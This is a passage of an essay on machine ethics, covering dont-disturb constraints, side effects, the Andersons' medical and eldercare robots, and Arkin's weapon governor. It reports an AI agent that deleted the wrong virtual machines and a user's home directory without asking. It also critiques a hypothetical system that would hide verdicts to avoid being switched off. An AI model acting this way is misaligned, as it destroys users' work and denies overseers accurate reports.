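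Someone also has to write the list of harms. This has advantages, because each user can have a different list and the agent never has to interpret the word "harm", which caused so much trouble in Asimov's stories. The person who writes the conditions makes the judgment, so this is operational morality even though the agent does the planning. But a written condition only approximates what that person cares about. The tape rule protects worthless files as strictly as irreplaceable ones. It also has a serious loophole, because a softbot could free the space by emptying paper.tex, and the blank file left under the same name would still satisfy the constraint. The softbot could do this without bad intentions, since its planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal within the rules.

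Weld and Etzioni wanted to show what kinds of technical problem the First Law raises, and did not claim to have found the right way to represent harm. They thought the most important open question was how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

### Side effects that nobody listed

Later researchers took up the same problem under the name "negative side effects." The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" put it first among five problems for current and future AI. Its standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase is in its way and the robot's instructions don't mention it. As *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains, a complicated environment contains so many kinds of "vases" that programmers probably can't write a penalty for each. This is the main objection to a dont-disturb list. It is a strong objection for a household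 robot but matters less on a computer, where one rule about copies can cover millions of files.

Some researchers looked for a general sign of damage that would make the list unnecessary. One candidate is irreversibility, which Weld and Etzioni had also relied on when they argued that most messes are easy to clean up. AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds, includes a task in which an agent has to get from one place to another without changing its surroundings in a way it can't undo. An agent that avoids such changes would avoid breaking the vase even if nobody had listed it. But it may avoid too much, because useful work often requires irreversible changes. Weld and Etzioni noted that making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, and asked how many. They suggested a third kind of constraint to limit the use of valuable resources, but finding the plan that used the least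 might mean examining every plan.

Another method, inverse reward design, has the agent treat its stated objective as incomplete evidence of what its designers wanted. The agent then has a reason to be cautious when it meets something they may not have considered. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* says the method avoids side effects "to some degree". The paper also argues that an agent can avoid side effects only if it understands how much everything around it matters compared with its objective. Such an agent would need much of the knowledge about values that Weld and Etzioni had tried to do without.

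### An agent that deleted the wrong machines

Language models now give software agents much of this knowledge, but such agents still destroy data. OpenAI's June report on its models, *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), includes a case that 李 (2026) described in *大模型安全拉响警报* for the Chinese technology site IT168. A user asked GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in a data centre) named 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them and, instead of asking the user, deleted machines 5, 6 and 7. This ended running processes and removed working copies of code. Sol acknowledged only afterwards that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

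A classical planner would probably not have made this mistake. Deleting machine 5 would not help delete machine 1, so the planner would have had no reason to include that step. A dont-disturb constraint would have been a second safeguard, requiring that any work on a machine either stay there or have a copy elsewhere. In explaining the mistake, OpenAI wrote that the model was too eager to finish its tasks and tended to assume that it could do anything its instructions did not clearly forbid. The 1994 design has the second problem too, because its agent treats everything that isn't on the dont-disturb list as allowed.

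The model also deleted users' files after its release. Jucan (2026) reports in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* that OpenAI confirmed this in July but called the rare deletions honest mistakes. According to The Decoder, they happened in "a handful" of cases, when users gave the model full access to their computers without a sandbox, which limits the files a program can reach. While trying to change a setting for a temporary directory, the model wiped the user's entire home directory. Weld and Etzioni's check would probably not have prevented this, because it compares the constraints with the effects an agent predicts, and the model apparently did not predict this one.

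A sandbox works even when the agent's predictions are wrong. So do regular backups, which put a copy of each file on the "tape" before any agent starts work. OpenAI responded to the deletions by steering users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards. It had already tested for the problem, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, had a section on avoiding accidental destruction of data. The next model still deleted people's files. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests.

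## The Andersons' machines that learn from ethicists' judgments

Weld and Etzioni's softbot could not trade one good against another. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, the philosopher who had criticised Asimov's laws, tried to derive such trade-offs from ethicists' judgments. After trying a simpler method, they collected cases on which ethicists agreed and had a program work out a rule that fitted every case.

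### JEREMY and the arithmetic of pleasure

Anderson and Anderson (2011) recall in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* that they first wanted to show that a program could compute the right action under a well-known ethical theory. They chose Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism because Bentham had described ethics as "moral arithmetic", and they named the program JEREMY.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains how JEREMY works. For each action, the user names the people it would affect and rates how pleasant the result would be for each of them, from very pleasurable (2) through neutral (0) to very displeasurable (–2). The user also rates each result as very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products, and recommends the action with the highest total.

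Suppose Tom wants to drive to the coast and his aunt isn't using her car. He could take it without asking, which she might mind a little, or he could ask first and risk her saying no.

| Action | Tom | His aunt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the car | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | –1 × 0.5 = –0.5 | 1.1 |
| Ask first | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.0 |

JEREMY recommends taking the car. The aunt's ownership of the car affects the total only through her annoyance, which Tom estimates himself. If he had rated her annoyance as very likely, taking the car would have scored 0.8 and JEREMY would have recommended asking.

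The Andersons and their colleague Chris Armen wanted a theory that never contradicts itself, covers every dilemma, is practical to follow, and matches the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought utilitarianism met the first three requirements but failed the last, because it allows people to violate someone's rights whenever doing so increases net pleasure. Their example was killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. On JEREMY's scales, five people who are very likely to be very pleased add 8, and the victim subtracts only 1.6.

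The Andersons turned instead to Ross's prima facie duties. Ross had left conflicts between duties to intuition, and the Andersons objected that people could then justify whatever they felt like doing by declaring the duty on their side the strongest. They wanted a procedure for settling such conflicts. They kept one element of utilitarianism by scoring how far an action satisfies or violates each duty, based on how intense the effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects.

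### A patient who refuses treatment

The resulting program, MedEthEx, advises a health care worker whose competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind, but cannot force the treatment on the patient.

The team began with an adviser because the task was narrow, the user could supply the facts, and the public would probably accept advice from a machine more readily than action. An adviser could also leave disputed cases to the user. They chose medicine partly because biomedical ethicists agree with each other more than ethicists in other fields do.

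MedEthEx uses three duties from a well-known textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Each action gets a score for each duty.

| Score | Avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) | Doing good (beneficence) | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Will probably prevent severe harm | Will probably improve the patient's life a lot | Accepts a refusal that seems fully autonomous |
| +1 | Will probably prevent some harm | Will probably improve it somewhat | Accepts a refusal that does not seem fully autonomous |
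| 0 | Makes no difference to harm | Neither action would improve it | Not used |
| –1 | Will probably allow some preventable harm | Gives up some improvement | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| –2 | Will probably allow severe preventable harm | Gives up a large improvement | Not used |

A patient's refusal is fully autonomous if they understand the situation and are sufficiently free of outside pressures, such as a lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain or irrational fear.

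In the team's first case, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses to take it because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medicine. Trying again to change his mind scores +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for doing good and –1 for autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores –2, –2 and +2. The ethicists chose to accept it, because he has made a fully autonomous decision about his own body. If the program just added the scores, it would recommend trying again, which totals 3, over accepting, which totals –2.

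MedEthEx instead uses the differences between the two actions' scores. In this case, accepting is 4 points worse on harm, 4 points worse on doing good and 3 points better on autonomy. The program has to learn from such differences when one action "supersedes" (is ethically preferable to) another. The team trained it on four cases.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right answer | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
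|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | –4 | –4 | +3 |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | –2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | –2 |
| Simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast | Try again | 0 | +4 | –2 |

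The last three columns give the right answer's advantage over the wrong one, so a negative number counts against the right answer.

### How the program finds a rule

The learning method is inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that is true of every correct example and false of every incorrect one. The team made the incorrect examples by swapping the two actions in each case. In the first case, "accept supersedes try again" is correct and "try again supersedes accept" is incorrect.

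The rule consists of clauses, and each clause sets a minimum difference for each duty. One action supersedes another if it meets all the minimums in any one clause. At the start, the minimums are so low that every action supersedes every other, so the rule covers all the incorrect examples as well as all the correct ones. The program then raises the minimums until the clause excludes the incorrect examples. If this also excludes a correct example, the program adds another clause to cover it.

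MedEthEx ended up with four clauses, one for each training case. The clause from the antibiotic case requires an advantage of at least 3 on autonomy and sets no condition on the other duties. The clause from the chemotherapy case requires an advantage of at least 1 on avoiding harm and allows a disadvantage of up to 2 on autonomy.

Together, the four clauses mean that a health care worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or give up a large benefit. Even a small preventable harm therefore justifies trying again, while a lost benefit must be large to do so. Anderson and colleagues noted that this agrees with Ross, who thought the duty not to harm was stronger than the duty to do good.

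This dilemma has only 18 possible cases. The harm at stake can be absent, moderate or severe, the benefit can be absent, moderate or large, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. After training on four cases, MedEthEx also gave the right answer in the other 14.

This is a smaller achievement than it sounds, because two short rules cover all eighteen cases. In the nine cases with a fully autonomous refusal, the right answer is always to accept. In the other nine, it is to try again unless there is no harm and at most a moderate benefit at stake. The method is more interesting than the result, because each piece of advice follows from a clause, and anyone who doubts the clause can look up the case it came from.

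The four training cases also rule out a simpler design, a weighted sum of the duties. In *GenEth*, a later paper, the Andersons say they had proved that such a sum could not capture the relationships between the duties. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights for avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. The chemotherapy case requires 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *n* + *b* must be greater than *a*. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*). Together they require 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible because the second and fourth cases require *a* to be positive.

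But the proof depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2, the weights *n* = 1.1, *b* = 0.6 and *a* = 1 would give the right answer in all 18 cases. The proof therefore rules out Gips's kind of formula only if we assume that full autonomy can score no more than 2.

### EthEl and the robot that brings the medicine

The Andersons next applied the principle to a machine that acts on its own. Their system EthEl, short for "ethical elder care", reminds a patient to take medicine and decides when to report a refusal. They programmed a version of it into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. *Robot Be Good*, their 2010 article in Scientific American, describes how the robot could find the patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to her and email an overseer, usually a doctor. They believed it was the first robot to use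 an ethical principle to determine its actions.

The overseer first enters when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to develop, how much good the medicine could do, and how long before that benefit is lost. The robot uses this information to calculate how the scores change over time.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* (Lucas and Comstock, 2015) gives figures for an imaginary patient called Edith. An hour after her tablet was due, when waiting would still do no harm, a reminder scores 0 for avoiding harm, 0 for doing good and –1 for autonomy, so EthEl leaves her alone. Later a reminder scores 1, 1 and –1, and later still 2, 2 and –1. The loss of autonomy stays the same while the reasons for disturbing her grow stronger, and at some point the principle favours a reminder.

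If the patient still doesn't take the medicine, the robot faces a second choice, whether to notify the overseer. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine a resident of a care home who is busy talking when the robot reminds him to take a medicine for his comfort. He says he will take it later. When the robot returns, he ignores it, although a doctor has warned that he will soon be in a lot of pain. Their story has no numbers, but the paper's learned rule favours notifying if this is at least 1 point better on harm or at least 3 points better on benefit. Plausible scores, in the order harm, benefit and autonomy, would be:

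| What happens | Notify | Don't notify | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He postpones a medicine that would make him a little more comfortable | 0, +1, –1 | 0, –1, +1 | 0, +2, –2 | The robot accepts this and comes back later |
| He ignores a second reminder and will soon be in pain | +1, +1, –1 | –1, –1, +1 | +2, +2, –2 | The robot tells a nurse |

The robot's principle omits an important part of the one MedEthEx learned, the test of whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous. As Scientific American states it, a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare. The overseer enters nothing about the patient's reasons. MedEthEx would advise a doctor to accept the religious patient's refusal of the antibiotic, but the robot would keep reminding the patient to take it and then email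 the doctor.

The robot's behaviour is defensible, because telling a doctor about a refusal is different from pressing the patient to give in, and the doctor can ask the patient for reasons that the robot cannot assess. The outcome is good for the woman who refuses her tablets if the email goes to a nurse who will listen to her, but worse if it goes to a relative who will insist that she take them.

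### GenEth and its test

MedEthEx started with three duties and a fixed range of scores for each. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that works out both the duties and their ranges in a dialogue with an ethicist. The program starts with no information about which duties matter and adds them as the ethicist enters cases.

In one demonstration, the ethicist entered a case in which the robot should notify the overseer because the patient would otherwise come to harm. GenEth inferred a duty to minimise harm. In the next case, only a little comfort was at stake, and the robot should not notify the overseer. GenEth proposed a duty to minimise benefit, because the right action produced less benefit. The ethicist rejected this, and the program asked what else could make it better to leave the patient alone. The ethicist then added respect for autonomy.

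In a third case, the medicine would relieve debilitating symptoms and the robot should notify. This case had the same scores as the second but the opposite answer, so GenEth reported a contradiction. The ethicist resolved it by widening the scale for benefit, so that a large benefit scored 2 and a small one 1. Writing judgments as numbers is useful because, when two verdicts conflict, someone has to name the difference between the cases or change one of the verdicts.

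The Andersons used GenEth to produce principles for four kinds of decision: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and taking control of a car from its driver. They then gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about such decisions and compared the ethicists' answers with the program's. They called this an Ethical Turing Test. It sets a higher standard than Allen, Varner and Zinser's comparative test because the machine has to match ethicists.

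The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of their 140 answers (88%). A majority agreed with it on each of the 28 questions, and all five agreed with it on 17.

These figures overstate how well the program did. About 60% of the questions were cases the Andersons had used to train it, so the test partly checked whether it had learned those cases. One of the five ethicists was also the project's own, and he or she agreed with the program every time. The other four, who had not chosen the training answers, disagreed with it on 3, 3, 4 and 7 questions, so they agreed with it on 95 out of 112, or 85%, which is still well above chance.

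Most of the disagreement concerned whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. The team had chosen medicine in 2006 because ethicists agreed more about it than about other fields. The Andersons replied that people are unlikely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine, and that agreement was clearer in the three areas that suit machines better. Their reply is reasonable, but the evidence for consensus is still weakest for the principle on which they had based their first robot.

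They also suggested that the ethicists would agree more often if the questions pointed more clearly to the relevant ethical features. That would probably raise the score, but it would make the test easier, because noticing those features is a large part of moral judgment.

### The 2018 eldercare robot

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) applied the method to a wider range of behaviour, in simulated and real robots. The earlier Nao mainly decided whether to remind a patient and whether to notify an overseer. The later robot chooses among six actions: charging its battery, reminding the patient, looking for tasks, engaging with the patient, warning her and notifying an overseer. It scores each action on seven duties, which include keeping commitments, staying ready for use and preventing a patient from lying still for too long.

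The scores depend on what the robot perceives, such as a low battery or a refused medicine. For example, when a reminder is due, reminding scores +1 for keeping commitments and every other action scores –1. Warning a patient scores –1 for respecting her autonomy, and notifying someone scores –2. The robot uses its principle to compare the actions in pairs, sorts them from best to worst and does the best one. It can repeat this about ten times a second.

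Arkin's ethical governor and Weld and Etzioni's constraints only exclude bad actions, but the principle also gives the robot a reason to go and help someone. Even charging the battery becomes an ethical choice, because a robot with a flat battery can't remind anyone. Michael Anderson has explained that the robot's duty to maintain itself exists for the user's sake and does not imply that the robot has moral status.

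Makers can also work through ethical questions themselves before a robot reaches anyone's home. Berlinger (2026) analysed documents from the team developing ElliQ, a companion robot for older people who live alone, and found that the documents preserve insights into ethical problems the team faced. The maker's chief executive co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent assessment.

### Whose consensus counts

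All these machines depend on agreement among ethicists. For MedEthEx, the agreed answers came from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from Susan Anderson, the only ethicist on the team. Three philosophers who share a tradition are a narrow basis for a consensus, even if most of their field would agree with them.

The Andersons reply that ethicists agree about far more cases than their public disputes suggest, because disagreements get more attention, just as disasters get more news coverage than good events. They also think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. This is plausible when the difficulty is weighing a carer's own interests against a patient's needs, since a robot has no family or need for sleep to consider. But it does not help with the conflict between a patient's welfare and her autonomy, which is the same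 whether a nurse or a robot cares for her.

The Andersons say that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. This is a good rule for choosing which jobs to give to robots, but it is harder to apply once a robot is at work, because a robot that applies a learned principle to a disputed case gets an answer with no sign that the case is disputed. In 2014, Anderson and Anderson considered attaching a degree of certainty to each clause of the principle as a remedy, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind it.

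Other researchers have surveyed the public instead of relying on ethicists. In an interview published in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson said that ethicists who know a field have expertise that others lack, but that discussions with the researcher Edmond Awad had changed her mind about driverless cars. She now thought the public should help decide what these cars do when someone may die, because people would then be more willing to accept the cars, which would kill fewer people than human drivers do. Her argument depends on saving lives rather than on the majority being likely to be right about ethics.

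### Who supplies the scores

The learned rule works on scores that a person has to supply. In the antibiotic case, the advice depends on the score for autonomy. If the doctor thinks the patient's faith is sincere and settled, she scores accepting his refusal at +2, and MedEthEx advises her to accept it. If she thinks he fears his family's reaction, she scores it at +1, and MedEthEx advises her to try again. The doctor therefore has to decide whether his refusal is really his own, which is the moral question people would argue about, before the program can apply its rule.

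To make this easier, the Andersons gave MedEthEx an interface where the user answers questions about the case. The program converts the answers into scores, using what ethicists know about the dilemma, so a doctor doesn't need to know what "+1 for nonmaleficence" means. Two doctors who get different advice can also compare their answers to find where they disagree. The questions only guide a doctor's judgment of the patient and cannot replace it.

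A robot that works alone has to rely on its sensors and on what its overseer has entered. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* describes a hard case, in which a robot may have to tell an intruder from a neighbour who has come because he heard a fall. No rule for weighing duties will help if the robot mistakes one for the other. Anderson and Anderson leave questions of time and probability to other parts of the system. This is a sensible way to divide the engineering, but much of the difficulty remains in those parts.

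### From a few cases to many

MedEthEx handles one dilemma with three duties and two actions, so critics can fairly ask whether it generalizes. The Andersons answer that robots will work in particular fields for the foreseeable future, and that each field involves a limited number of duties. By this reasoning, a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine needs a principle for giving reminders, not a complete theory of ethics.

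In *Towards Moral Machines*, the interviewers Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos asked whether a finite set of principles could enable a machine to recognise every situation that calls for ethical judgment. Susan Anderson replied that the machine would not need to recognise them, because it would apply its principle to everything it does, however trivial. This prevents the robot from treating a moral choice as merely technical, but the robot could still miss a fact that its duties don't cover.

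The learned rules can also contradict themselves, as the driving principle in *GenEth* does. GenEth learned this principle from six cases. One clause makes an action preferable if it does better at keeping the car in its lane, and another if it does better at preventing harm to people. Suppose a driver is swerving out of her lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and keep her in it. The first clause makes taking control better than leaving her alone, and the second makes it worse. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other, which violates the team's first requirement for an ethical theory, that it should not contradict itself. A robot could not reliably use such a principle to sort its actions from best to worst.

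This happens because none of the six cases involves a choice between staying in lane and saving a life. MedEthEx has the same weakness when a treatment would greatly improve a patient's life but also do severe harm. None of its 18 cases includes such a treatment, because the harm and the benefit always favour trying again.

The Andersons acknowledged that the driving principle came from few cases and was incomplete, and they expected further cases to refine it. Entering the pedestrian as a seventh case would force GenEth to change the clause about lanes, but someone would have to think of that case first. More duties can conflict in more ways, and a principle that fits all its training cases may still fail on a new one.

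### A utilitarian rival

The Andersons had rejected utilitarianism because it conflicts with ethicists' intuitions. Lucas and Comstock argue that this begs the question. The Andersons praise Ross's theory for allowing "needed exceptions", but a moral theory should determine whether people's usual exceptions are justified.

Lucas and Comstock prefer a form of utilitarianism in which an action need only have good enough results for everyone, not the best possible ones. They describe a hypothetical machine, HedonMed, that would reason this way. When it lacked the time or information for a full calculation, it would use rules of thumb that resemble Ross's duties. They took this idea from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought people should follow ordinary moral rules in daily life because those rules usually lead to good results.

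They conclude that their theory gives the same answer as the Andersons' on when a robot should override an elderly patient's wishes. If so, robots built on either theory would give the same reminders at the same times, and their good behaviour in that case is no evidence that duties are a better foundation than happiness.

Part of the resemblance, however, comes from how they describe EthEl. They say it adds up the three scores for each action and chooses the action with the higher total, which would already make it close to a utilitarian machine. The learned rule does not add the scores, and in the antibiotic case adding them would give the wrong answer.

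As Lucas and Comstock read it, EthEl would never override a patient whose decision is fully autonomous. HedonMed would do so on rare occasions, when her welfare required it, because it counts autonomy only as a part of her welfare. People who think a competent adult may refuse a life-saving drug will prefer the Andersons' rule, while those who think a good nurse would keep trying may prefer HedonMed.

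HedonMed would also be hard to supervise. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* proposes that it start with verdicts close to those of medical experts and move away from them as it learns more about what makes people happy. If it calculated that users would switch it off because they found a decision inhumane, it would have a decisive reason not to return that decision. Users would then see only the conclusions it predicted they would tolerate, so they could not tell from its advice how far its reasoning had moved from their own. The Andersons' principle can also be wrong, but a doctor can read its clauses and see which cases they came from.

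## Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an ethical check for robots that carry missiles. Their mistakes could do far more harm than those of the Andersons' robot, which might disturb a patient or, at worst, cause her to miss a dose of medicine. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years. He planned to survey soldiers, roboticists and policymakers in the first year, design a system in the second and build a prototype in the third.

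In 2008, Arkin told The New York Times his hypothesis that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". He argued for it at length in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he thought a robot only had to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because even that would save civilian lives. He did not expect any robot to be perfectly ethical.

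Arkin gave several reasons to think this possible. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. It could have better sensors than a soldier and combine reports from many sources faster. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, and a robot need not share this tendency. Arkin thought it had contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working among soldiers might also report crimes, and soldiers who knew this might commit fewer.

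The first reason is the strongest, since it depends only on an army's willingness to lose a machine. The point about emotion is weaker, because a robot without anger also has no pity. Arkin answered that the laws of war already require much of the compassion a soldier should show, such as protecting the wounded.

### What the Army's survey measured

Arkin relied on a survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office to show how far soldiers fall short. The respondents were 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, who answered anonymously in the late summer and autumn of 2006. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it wasn't necessary. More than a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to get important information, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

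| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had ethics training but still faced situations where they didn't know what to do | 28% | 31% |

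In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official stressed that the troops with such thoughts had not acted on them. That claim may be true of torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the 10% who reported mistreating people or their property.

The survey shows that many troops held views that conflicted with the laws of war. But it did not count unlawful killings, which Arkin's system is meant to prevent, and it included abuses such as kicking, which an armed drone could not commit. It also compares soldiers with the standard they are supposed to meet rather than with a robot.

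Better training might also narrow the gap. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) studied a programme in which officers in Iraq discussed film clips with their troops for 60 to 90 minutes. In surveys of one brigade before and after the training, the share who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The two surveys used separate samples of the brigade, and the training may have taught soldiers what not to admit. Still, the results count against Arkin's conclusion that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in battle, even with training. However, the best predictor of misconduct was how much intense combat a soldier had been through, which supports him.

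### How the governor decides

Arkin named the ethical governor after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes it as a component between a robot's control software and its weapons that permits or blocks each attack the software proposes. In the group's simulations, the control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

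The governor uses two kinds of rule. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, a military's instructions on when its forces may fire. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement and specify what the robot must attack on a given mission. With *m* prohibitions and *n* obligations, the condition for firing is:

*D* ∧ ¬*F*₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬*F*ₘ ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ) ∧ *P*

*D* means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each *F* is true if a prohibition applies, and each *O* is true if an obligation does. *P* means that the expected harm to civilians is acceptable for this target. A single applicable prohibition blocks an attack. Even if none applies, the robot fires only if an obligation requires it to.

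This makes the governor stricter than Weld and Etzioni's softbot, which may do anything that is not forbidden. How much stricter depends on the orders. If a commander tells the robot to engage every enemy convoy in an area, the second requirement excludes very little.

The group based one test on the US military's decision in 2006 not to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. In the test, a simulated drone finds enemy fighters in a cemetery, inside the zone where it may attack. One rule prohibits attacking a target near a cultural landmark, and the cemetery counts as a landmark. The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the human commander.

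### A convoy near a hospital

In a second simulation, the drone carries Hellfire missiles and 500-pound guided bombs. It finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The governor then works through its checks:

1. The drone has identified the convoy, and no prohibition applies to attacking it there.
2. An obligation does apply, because the orders for this mission require the drone to engage enemy convoys.
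3. The collateral damage estimator, the part that predicts harm to civilians, selects the most effective weapon. The prototype gives the bomb a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 20% for a Hellfire missile.
4. The estimator tries different release positions. It rejects one that would damage the hospital, which a prohibition protects, and rules out damage to the apartment building as too much harm for this target.
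5. It finds a position that leaves both buildings intact, and the governor permits the attack. The people in the taxi may die.

The governor permits those possible deaths because a table sets how much harm is allowed at each of five levels of military importance. Level 1 allows none, level 2 allows a low amount, levels 3 and 4 allow a medium amount, and level 5 allows a high amount. The convoy is at level 2, and the harm to the taxi counts as low.

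Arkin's group invented these values to demonstrate the software. In a real system, someone would have to choose them and so decide how many civilians may die for a convoy, just as whoever sets the weights in Gips's formula decides how much Ben matters.

The estimate of harm also depends on simple assumptions. In the prototype, the bomb damages buildings within 500 feet and harms civilians within 2,000 feet. It could therefore leave a hospital standing even though the patients inside were well within the range for harming civilians. The conclusion that few civilians would be hurt seems to rest on the assumption that people inside an undamaged building are safe.

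### A quantity modelled on guilt

The governor works before an attack. Afterward, a second component, the ethical adaptor, compares the harm the attack caused with the harm estimated beforehand. If the harm was significantly worse than predicted, the adaptor raises a number called guilt. Criticism from a human operator can also raise it. As the number grows, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. When the number reaches its maximum, the adaptor switches off all of them, and the robot can do only jobs such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed the mission. The number never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

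Arkin, in *Moral Emotions for Robots*, explains that guilt suits this purpose because it can lead people to change how they act. The robot feels nothing, and the mathematics comes from a psychological model of when people feel guilty. Apart from two adjustments that don't affect the example below, the calculation is:

guilt = *a*(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃ + *w*₄*h*₄)

Each *h* is an amount of harm and each *w* is its weight. The factor *a* is smaller for more important missions, so the same harm produces less guilt.

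In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter drops a bomb after predicting no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The mission is of middling importance, so *a* is 0.75, and the maximum is 100.

| Harm | Amount | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | 0 | ∞ | Treated as 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond the permitted level | 1 | 50 | 50 |
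| Damage to civilian buildings beyond the permitted level | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The contributions add up to 77, and multiplying by 0.75 gives 57.75. The two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75. Almost all the rest comes from the harm exceeding what the target justified. If the estimator had predicted the harm correctly, the adaptor would have added nothing, and the robot's guilt would have stayed at zero despite the deaths in the taxi.

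Arkin and colleagues call the weights arbitrary placeholders, but changing them would not alter this feature. The feature makes sense as a safety device, because a robot whose predictions have just failed should not keep using its largest bombs. But it is an odd model of guilt, since a decent soldier may feel guilty about deaths he expected and the law allowed.

### Proving that an action is permitted

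Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed a more demanding check in 2005 and 2006. In their approach, a robot must prove that an action is permitted before taking it, using a written ethical code and the facts of the situation. People must also be able to have the proof explained in ordinary English. The proofs use deontic logic, which has symbols for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Their version also records which agent has each obligation, so it can handle several robots working together.

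They illustrated the idea with two robots on a night shift in an intensive care unit. The first looks after a patient on life support whom doctors expect to recover. It could end the life support so that surgeons could use the patient's organs to save five other people. The second looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. It could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

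The hospital must choose among four codes. One requires both harsh actions, another forbids both, and the other two each cover only one of the robots. The designers also specify how good each combination of actions would be. In the best outcome, the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the drug on time. Software then tries to prove, for each code, that robots following it will produce this outcome. It succeeds only with the code that forbids both harsh actions. A code that only requires the second robot to deliver the drug fails because it leaves open what the first robot will do.

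Arkin's governor looks for a prohibition that applies, so a missing fact can let an attack through. If its evidence doesn't include a nearby hospital, the rule that protects hospitals has no effect. A robot that must prove an action is permitted would stop in that case and people would take over, provided that its code required it to establish that no hospital was nearby.

But a proof's conclusion is only as reliable as its premises. In the hospital example, the designers specified that ending life support leads to a bad outcome. The software checks which code is consistent with that judgment, but it does not check whether the judgment is right.

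In an interview on Robohub, Arkin acknowledged Bringsjord's work with deontic logic but said that his own group mostly used a simpler logic, because the rules were often so explicit. He and his colleagues thought deontic logic would be better suited to health care, where robots might need to reason more deeply about what they owe to people.

### Whether robots can recognise civilians

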